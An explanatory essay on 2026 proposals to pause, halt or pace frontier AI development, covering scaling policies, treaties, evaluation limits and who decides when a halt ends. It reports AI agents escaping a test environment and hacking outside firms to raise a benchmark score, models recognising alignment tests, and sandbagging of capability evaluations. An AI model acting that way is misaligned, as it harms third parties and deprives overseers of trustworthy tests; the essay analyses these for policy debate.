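Six weeks is not much time, since at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by only about 30% in that period. Anthropic could also keep using its existing models for research throughout. Still, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, which is more than its critics in February expected. The decision did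 not hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7% when trading opened that morning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is conditional, but it specifies no test for the condition and leaves Anthropic as the only judge of whether it has been met.

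### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty would take the decision away from the companies. The group proposed it in a 2024 TIME article and developed it in a 2025 paper by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a colleague. Countries that signed, ideally including the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would decide when AI had reached that point.

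The institutes would set a compute threshold, adding other measures if compute proved too crude. Any model above the threshold would face audits during development at intervals the institutes approved. Their testers would see some or all of a model's inner workings, not just its answers. Private auditors could check whether the developer had good security and a sound safety culture. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, the governments would have to make sure that development paused.

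The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. The Existential Risk Observatory rejected the exemption that some other drafters have proposed for an international research institute. Governments would enforce the treaty by tracking chip sales, requiring cloud companies to report their customers' computing use, and inspecting data centres.

The main recommendations contain no procedure for ending a pause. In 2024 the group suggested that a laboratory could build more general AI if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%. Presumably, a paused developer could resume after persuading the institutes that the risk had become acceptable. If so, the pause would last until they were persuaded. The recommendations also leave open what would happen if the British institute found a model too dangerous and the Chinese one did not.

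The group presented the 0.002% figure as the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, but its 2025 paper cites a US goal of 0.01% a year for accidents that damage a reactor's core, which is five times as high. The figure would also be hard to apply. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has failure rates for loss of control. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing from experience alone that the risk is as low as 0.002% a year would take about 150,000 accident-free years of operation, so in practice the institutes would have to rely on judgement.

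### The case for waiting for a trigger

A halt that starts today gives up the benefits of further progress whether or not the danger is near. A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities allows continued work on existing products and specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding new medicines, and on general-purpose AI until it becomes dangerous. If the danger turns out to be decades away, the world gets decades of progress that a halt would have prevented.

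A conditional treaty would impose some burdens before any pause is triggered. The institutes could order an effective pause only if somebody were already counting chips, inspecting data centres and auditing large models. Governments would therefore need much of the monitoring in MIRI's treaty from the first day, with the same intrusion and risk of abuse. But they would avoid what is probably the larger drawback of MIRI's treaty, the loss of benefits from AI that developers would otherwise build before the trigger.

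Agreement may also be easier to reach before dangerous capabilities appear. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, compared worrying about extinction from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Somebody who thinks that could still support a conditional treaty, because he would expect its conditions never to be met. Governments that don't yet know whose company will build the first dangerous model may find it easier to accept a rule that binds whoever does. Once one company is clearly ahead, its government has a reason to refuse.

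The weakness of this argument is that people who sign a promise because they expect it never to bind them have little reason to keep it when it does. Anthropic promised to pause when the higher levels of danger were still hypothetical, then withdrew the promise as its models got closer to them, giving as its reason that its rivals had not made the same promise. A treaty would remove that excuse by binding the rivals too, but governments can reconsider as companies do, and an American president who thinks the United States is winning might refuse to stop when a foreign safety institute tells him to.

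### What the tests can miss

Halt advocates doubt that anyone would notice the triggering capability in time. Testers can only show what they managed to get a model to do, and users may later get it to do more. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low, but such omissions can make a dangerous model look harmless.

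A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do otherwise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

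The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that its suspicion changed its behaviour. The figure would also be less worrying if the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, because it would then have no reason to treat tests differently. Testers most need to know how much the behaviour changes when the suspicion goes away, which is difficult to measure when the suspicion is almost always there.

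The institute was studying alignment evaluations, which examine what a model chooses to do, whereas most triggers depend on what a model is able to do. A model could spoil a capability test only by deliberately doing badly, known as sandbagging, and developers can make this harder by training it on the task and rewarding success. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research avoids the problem by relying largely on how fast the company's models improve, which would be hard for a single model to fake. However, this approach can detect an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" and that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

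Evaluation awareness is probably a bigger problem after the trigger, when the developer has to show that the model is safe enough to continue. For developers at the threshold it met in November, Anthropic recommends considering whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A company that took this seriously might find it fairly easy to establish that a model had reached the threshold, but almost impossible to show that it was safe enough to continue.

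Even a perfect test of a finished model comes after the model has been built, when a spy can steal its weights and staff may already be using it for their own work. This is part of MIRI's answer to people who would rather pause later. Defenders of triggers reply that developers should test during training and demand strong security before a model is dangerous, and the conditional treaty provides for both. These checks help if capabilities arrive gradually, but a model that improves sharply between two tests would still get past them. Faster AI research would also require more frequent tests.

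### Companies as their own judges

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The company also writes the rules, and it has changed them at convenient moments. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the threats its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it announced that it had applied that level of security to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but an outside regulator would have been a better judge of it.

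Anthropic redefined its research threshold three times between February and July 2026, and said this was because self-accelerating AI is hard to define in measurable terms. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

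The counterargument is that METR could examine private evidence and publish its disagreement, which few industries allow. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must send any significantly redacted risk report covering it to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The oversight trust must approve the reviewer, and at least 200 employees see the full text. But a reviewer can only comment, and Anthropic could redact even what METR published.

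Anthropic did declare that it had met the threshold, nine days before its shares began trading, when it had obvious reasons to keep quiet. This is only weak evidence in favour of self-reporting, because the declaration did not oblige the company to stop anything. If meeting the threshold had meant halting all training, its executives would have had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to interpret the evidence differently. The more a trigger costs a company, the less anyone should trust the company to report it, so a trigger that requires a pause needs an outside judge, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty.

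### Whether scaling policies displaced calls to stop

Soon after the first responsible scaling policy appeared, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe raised a political objection. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed these policies because a stop seemed infeasible. They called it lying to stay silent about that belief. Because of this silence, they wrote, people had told them many times that theirs was a minority view in the field and that there was an acceptable way to continue. The Alignment Research Center, which promoted the policies, had described them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which Leahy and Gabe thought made a moratorium look extreme.

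Readers objected to that word. One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it might pass, without deceiving anyone. Another asked whether most of the people in question held the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. If they think triggers are the better policy, they aren't hiding anything by saying so.

Leahy and Gabe accused Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, of "the loudest silence". Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that a durable and well-enforced global pause would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. He didn't want a pause to be the only option because it would be costly and politically difficult, and he thought scaling policies could get most of the benefit and make regulation easier to pass.

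GovAI credits scaling policies with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policies were an alternative to a moratorium because they included a promise to stop if safety fell behind, and some people supported them for that reason. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. Its policy still includes reports and security projects, but the company would now only consider pausing.

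It is harder to show that the policies prevented a halt. No government was close to ordering one in 2023, and calls for prohibition grew louder in 2025 and 2026, after a dozen companies had adopted such frameworks. The policies may have given politicians a convenient reason to wait, but it was one of many.

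## Preparing to slow down without stopping now

Scaling policies relied on each company to stop itself, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so because its rivals had made no such promise. During 2026 many people inside the AI companies came to favour instead building the means to slow every developer at once, and deciding later whether to use them. Under this kind of slowing, which they call "pacing", capabilities would keep growing but at a deliberately lower rate. Pacing is a form of "capability restraint", which Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe development needs alongside safety progress and risk evaluation.

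### Anthropic's June report

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out a version of the plan in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. They began with how much of its AI development the company had already handed to AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026.

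People still chose which problems to work on. If models learned to do that too, an AI could design and train its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark worried that small faults in one model's alignment could compound in the models it built, until people lost control. They didn't think this was inevitable, but thought it could happen before most institutions were ready.

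Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have the "option" to slow or temporarily pause. Some headlines, such as SiliconANGLE's, presented this as a demand for a global pause. Fortune (2026) came closer, reporting that Anthropic advocated a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Even that overstates their position, because they described what a meaningful pause would need and did not ask anyone to begin one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* gives the best short summary, reporting the company's view that leading developers "should be ready to slow down". A company that wants the option to pause can be satisfied even if nobody ever uses it.

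Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its leading rivals did the same and everyone could check that they had. That condition is hard to meet because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many innocent uses, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. Favaro and Clark point out that the inspection systems behind earlier arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, took decades to build, and add, "We don't have that long." One lab could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which company was in front.

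### The employees' statement in July

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

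A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the statement, which had 1,224 signatures at the time, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that the pace of progress could then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

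The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't say how dangerous AI would have to become before a slowdown began, or who would decide. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Someone who thinks it is too early to slow down can still want the tools for a slowdown to be ready.

The signatories disagreed about what the tools were for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement before joining OpenAI, also signed. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A government cannot tell from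 the signatures how many of these people would support an actual slowdown.

The signatories were also a small minority of staff, though they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed by the first evening. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

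Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. He also objected that the signatories wanted to use the extra time for things like security measures and stronger oversight, which he considers useless against a superintelligence that can improve itself. If he is right, a slowdown spent on those things would delay the danger without reducing it. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought this was necessary to get important people to sign.

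### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had previously argued that substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would simply keep going. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had convinced him to slow down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

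1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company is keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
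3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

The first step matters most for the other two, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The second step raises a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages the labs from working together on safety. A coordinated pause would raise this problem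 most acutely. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company would benefit from rules that slow everyone equally, since it would keep its lead. That is a reason to have somebody else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

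The US government's response was an accord on superintelligence, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had little to do with pace, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

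In his November sequel, Amodei turned the three steps into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly a company could use a new model to improve the next one, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Lotz reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

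### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own proposal on the day Amodei's sequel appeared, 30 November. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

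- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham did not call for a slowdown, but his first guardrail, taken literally, might require one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A developer that had to show that people could always step in might therefore be unable to justify training a more powerful model. A looser standard, such as requiring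 an off switch and a plan for using it, would hardly slow anyone down. The institute was due to publish more detailed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Until then, Britain would be asking other countries to accept guardrails that it had not imposed on its own developers.

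### What had been done by early December

Most of the progress was on Amodei's first step, and most of that was at his own company.

| Amodei's step | Done by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them, and METR has published an assessment of its research | A law requiring every frontier company to admit them |
| Democratic coordination | Six companies have signed the voluntary White House accord | Limits on the rate of progress, and clear antitrust protection |
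| Global coordination | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Britain has proposed the Manchester Compact | An agreed way to verify that developers have slowed down |

The first row is a real change, since METR could see evidence that no outsider had seen before. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgement.

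Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next training run and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), delaying the training run helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The newspaper also noted that Amodei had recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

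### The missing numbers

In June, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". No proposal made in 2026, including Anthropic's own, specified all three for the industry as a whole. OpenAI came closest to describing a trigger when it endorsed the July statement and said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, but it gave no figure. Amodei wants to start slowing now, so he needs no trigger, but in September he didn't say how much slower developers should go or for how long.

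The rate of progress makes a large difference. Suppose, as an arbitrary threshold, that models become critically dangerous when they can do a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, on METR's tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November, so they were about 2.6 doublings away. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, they would get there in about nine and a half months. If developers slowed to the older trend of a doubling every seven months, it would take about 18 months, or roughly nine months longer. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". To gain one year, developers would have to cut the current pace by more than half, to a doubling about every eight months. To gain two, they would have to stretch the doubling time to almost thirteen months.

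Anthropic's waiting period would gain much less time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei recommended for everyone would total 360 to 540 days, which might achieve the lower end of what he wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

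Like Scher, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the race to driving through fog, at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that estimate to 85, and he thinks the only safe thing to do is stop. Driving slowly in fog can be sensible if the driver will see the edge in time to brake, so whether slowing AI development is sensible depends on how well embedded evaluators and safety tests can detect danger in advance. Neither Amodei nor the other supporters of pacing have specified what the evaluators would need to see before telling a company to stop.

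The exit condition is also vague. Companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe, but Amodei didn't define "adequate." An evaluator who thought a company had taken too little time would need some authority to hold it back.

Leaving the numbers out is reasonable because nobody knows the right ones, and because people who would argue over any particular figure can agree to build the tools. But it also means that if governments build the tools and then cannot agree on when to use them, development continues at full speed by default.

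### Whether the companies could have asked for more

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, correctly objected that the companies had not called for a pause. The usual reply is that any company that stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals.

That reply explains why Anthropic doesn't stop by itself for a year, but not why the companies asked only for tools. They could have asked governments for a binding stop on all of them, as ControlAI does, and no company would have had to go first. The companies can also manage short stops alone. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has now delayed a run by six weeks.

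Amodei gives other reasons for not wanting a stop. In November he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim about safety more than he argues for it. ControlAI asks why the companies don't seek the stop that the danger seems to call for, but Amodei, at least, doesn't think the danger calls for one, so the objection and the reply are partly about different questions.

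### Stopping early or late

Supporters of pacing have to explain why slowing down makes sense now if it didn't when the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time, he says, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

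An experiment in Anthropic's June report supports him. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, researchers in 2023 had no models that could do anything like this, so a year of alignment research probably achieves more now than it would have then.

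Amodei's argument is weaker for the other things people could have done with the time. The 2023 letter also called for new regulators, audits and a way to track computing power, none of which required better models to study. If inspection systems take decades to build, as Anthropic says, three more years would have been valuable. But governments could have done this work without a pause, so this is mainly a reason to have started preparing earlier.

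Amodei's argument supports pacing over a halt less than it seems to. If today's models are a gold mine for research, researchers could keep studying them while governments banned the training of more powerful ones. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models. The research case for slow progress over a halt therefore depends on researchers soon needing to study more capable models. That is plausible, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. They conclude that nobody should build such systems yet, whereas Amodei would build them carefully and study them.

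Halt advocates also think that waiting makes any later stop harder to enforce, partly because chips spread while algorithms improve. At the speeds given earlier for Nvidia's H100, a developer needed about 2,600 of them to train GPT-4 in three months. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since March 2023, it now takes a little over 40 to train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspectors can find a building with thousands of chips much more easily than a room with 40. GPT-4 was not dangerous enough to justify searching for such rooms. If a future model is, the number of chips needed to copy it will fall in the same way, and the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to check.

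Dangerous models are harder to control than chips because people can copy them. The best models with public weights are only months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists and nobody restricts the release of weights, downloadable models will soon match what publicly available frontier models can do. A pause that began when a frontier company found a dangerous capability would then have to work very quickly or cover open models too. This argument would be much weaker if the gap widened or if developers of open models began to hold back their most dangerous systems.

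The third worry is that no clear warning will come before it is too late. The events of 2026 count partly against this, because the Hugging Face attack was a clear warning that did little damage and helped change Amodei's mind. Defenders of waiting can reasonably say that this is how a late slowdown is supposed to work. Halt advocates can answer that the companies responded to the warning with a training pause at OpenAI, some weeks of delay at Anthropic and requests for government help. They now see a bigger problem in the risk that people may not do enough when a warning arrives.

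Each side therefore depends on conditions it cannot guarantee. Amodei's approach requires a workable way to slow down by the time the danger is close, and governments and companies must be willing to use it when they have the most to lose. The case for a halt requires the danger to be close enough, or waiting to be harmful enough, to justify giving up the benefits of better AI now. The halt must also last until researchers have made good use of the time. If critical capabilities are ten years away, Amodei's approach looks much better, because governments would have time to build the tools for a slowdown and could learn from stronger models.

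Amodei doesn't think they are ten years away. He fears that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, in which case governments would need a way to slow development by some time between March and September 2027. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so even if Britain gets its Manchester Compact, the agreement may come later than that.

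## Who decides that a halt may end, and on what evidence

Any halt short of a permanent ban needs a way for development to resume. The main proposals since 2023 differ widely on who would decide when to resume, and some don't specify anyone.

| Proposal | What starts the stop | What ends it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter (2023) | Labs agree, or governments impose a moratorium | At least six months pass | Each lab, in practice | Labs may resume after six months |
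| MIRI agreement (2025) | Entry into force | A later decision, with no test in the text | The United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues |
| PauseAI's treaty (2024 and 2025) | Adoption | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency | The pause continues |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Adoption | Not before broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Presumably governments | The prohibition continues |
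| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024 and 2025) | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | Presumably the institutes' approval | The institutes judge, governments enforce | Development continues until the institutes object, then the pause continues |
| Company thresholds | A model reaches a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready | The safeguards are ready | The company | Development continues until the threshold, and often after it if rivals are careless |

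### Who has to prove what

The default rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. If development continues by default, a government that wants to stop a model has to show that the model is dangerous. If the stop continues by default, the developer has to show that the model is safe. This matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose inspectors audit a model and estimate the chance that it could escape human control at between 1% and 20%. They have shown neither that it is dangerous nor that it is safe, so development would continue under the first rule and remain halted under the second.

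*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two positions on the burden of proof. Luca Righetti expects that policymakers will have to prove danger, and wants tests that would convince them. A model that answers biology questions well may still not help a novice make a weapon, but a randomised trial with novices would be hard to dismiss. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the burden on developers, who would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other dangerous industries do. Ideally, developers would prove that they understood how their systems reach conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil admit that this isn't possible in practice and suggest that regulators may have to rely on broader risk assessments.

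The Conditional AI Safety Treaty seems to contain both rules. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that safety institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". In the next sentence, they recommend that governments pause development if the institutes determine that a model does pose one. The model in the example above would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second. The first rule is probably closer to what the drafters want, because the institutes may also demand a safety case from the developer, but a company's lawyers would argue for the second.

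Which side should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a government thinks that approving a catastrophic model would be 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one. It should approve a model only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 101, or about 1%. At 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A refusal is also easier to reverse, since the developer can come back with better evidence, although some people who would have benefited in the meantime never will.

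If extinction is a realistic possibility, this arithmetic supports requiring developers to prove safety. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would approve the model at either ratio and see the demand for proof as pure delay.

### What would count as proof

A safety case is the most developed answer. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

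- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could cause one despite the controls, but is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first argument is by far the easiest to support, but it can't be made for superintelligence as MIRI defines it. The second requires controls that would hold against a system smarter than their designers. The third requires a solution to alignment, and the fourth requires a safety case for the advisers first.

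A safety case also covers one system in one setting. It could justify letting a careful developer carry out a particular training run, but not raising the limit for everyone else.

Scher and colleagues suggested a different kind of evidence, a record of alignment successes lasting years. A record is harder to fake than a single argument, because other researchers have time to find the mistakes. But somebody has to decide which successes count, preferably before companies with billions of dollars at stake start claiming them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that governments could list the problems in advance, as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems, and sketches three candidates:

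1. **Mathematical guarantees.** Researchers work out what algorithm a model has learned and prove that it meets a written safety requirement. Many developers treat this as intractable.
2. **Resistance to attack.** Testers with good incentives spend a fixed time trying to make a capable model produce harmful output, and fail.
3. **A complete explanation.** Researchers list all the concepts a model computes with, and show that these account for what it does.

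Finke recommends none of the three and thinks none would be enough alone. An experiment he cites shows how the second could mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The model would have passed under a treaty that required only the 3,000-hour test.

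His ratings of possible exit conditions show a more general difficulty in finding one that is both verifiable and accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has passed. He rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy. A date is easy to check but isn't evidence of progress on alignment. He rates progress in preparedness, which includes alignment and society's ability to cope, high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability.

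Years without an AI accident would be easier to count, but they would be weak evidence because the models in use during a halt would be ones governments already considered safe enough to permit. Finke adds that someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

Governments could instead ask experts to weigh all of this. Finke imagines a council that estimates the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. As he words the rule, governments would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower *with* it, which is backwards. He presumably means they should end it once it no longer reduces the risk by much.

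Even with the rule corrected, governments might not accept the answer. A government might care more about unemployment than the council did, or accept more risk. Governments would also have to define consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If "consensus" meant that nine in ten experts put that chance below 1%, the field would be far from consensus. If it meant that a simple majority put it below 10%, the condition appears, from the same survey, to have been met before the halt began.

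The other half of the 2025 statement's condition is public consent, which is not evidence of safety. People can reasonably refuse a safe technology because they dislike what it would do to their jobs or who would own it. A treaty would therefore need to treat consent as a separate requirement and specify whose consent counts and how to measure it, whether by polls, referendums or votes in parliaments. Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse in most countries.

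Older treaties offer little guidance on how to decide that a halt may end. Finke examined eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None contained criteria for declaring that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

### Who can keep the halt in place

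Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can lift the halt only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either country can therefore keep the halt in place alone, even if the other government, alignment researchers and the rest of the world want to resume.

Adding members to the Council would make the halt even harder to lift, because each new member could refuse. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of agreeing to lift the halt and they decide independently. Two governments would both agree 64% of the time, and five would all agree 33% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence each other.

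A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. If American companies were better placed to restart, China could refuse to lift the halt until the United States made concessions on trade or Taiwan. A frustrated member could still withdraw, so the veto guarantees only that the halt stays legally in force.

Finke recommends almost the opposite default. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Since an extension also needs agreement, a government that wanted to resume could apparently do so by rejecting both the conditions and the extension and waiting for the agreement to expire.

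Requiring everyone to agree therefore favours the default, which is the halt in MIRI's draft and the right to resume in Finke's. A government should prefer MIRI's default if it fears a premature restart more than an endless halt, and Finke's if it fears an endless halt more.

One less extreme option is Finke's suggestion to let a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. Governments could also keep MIRI's veto but require any member that uses it to publish its reasons and describe the evidence that would change its mind. Members could still vote no, but a purely commercial refusal would be more embarrassing.

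Some exit conditions create unintended vetoes. Finke points out that if governments made resuming conditional on a single global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the agreement in force by staying out.

### Why approving progress is harder than stopping it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes between "red-lighting", which is simply halting further progress, and "green-lighting", which is approving further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks an international agreement should probably allow for both, but expects green-lighting to be considerably harder to run between countries.

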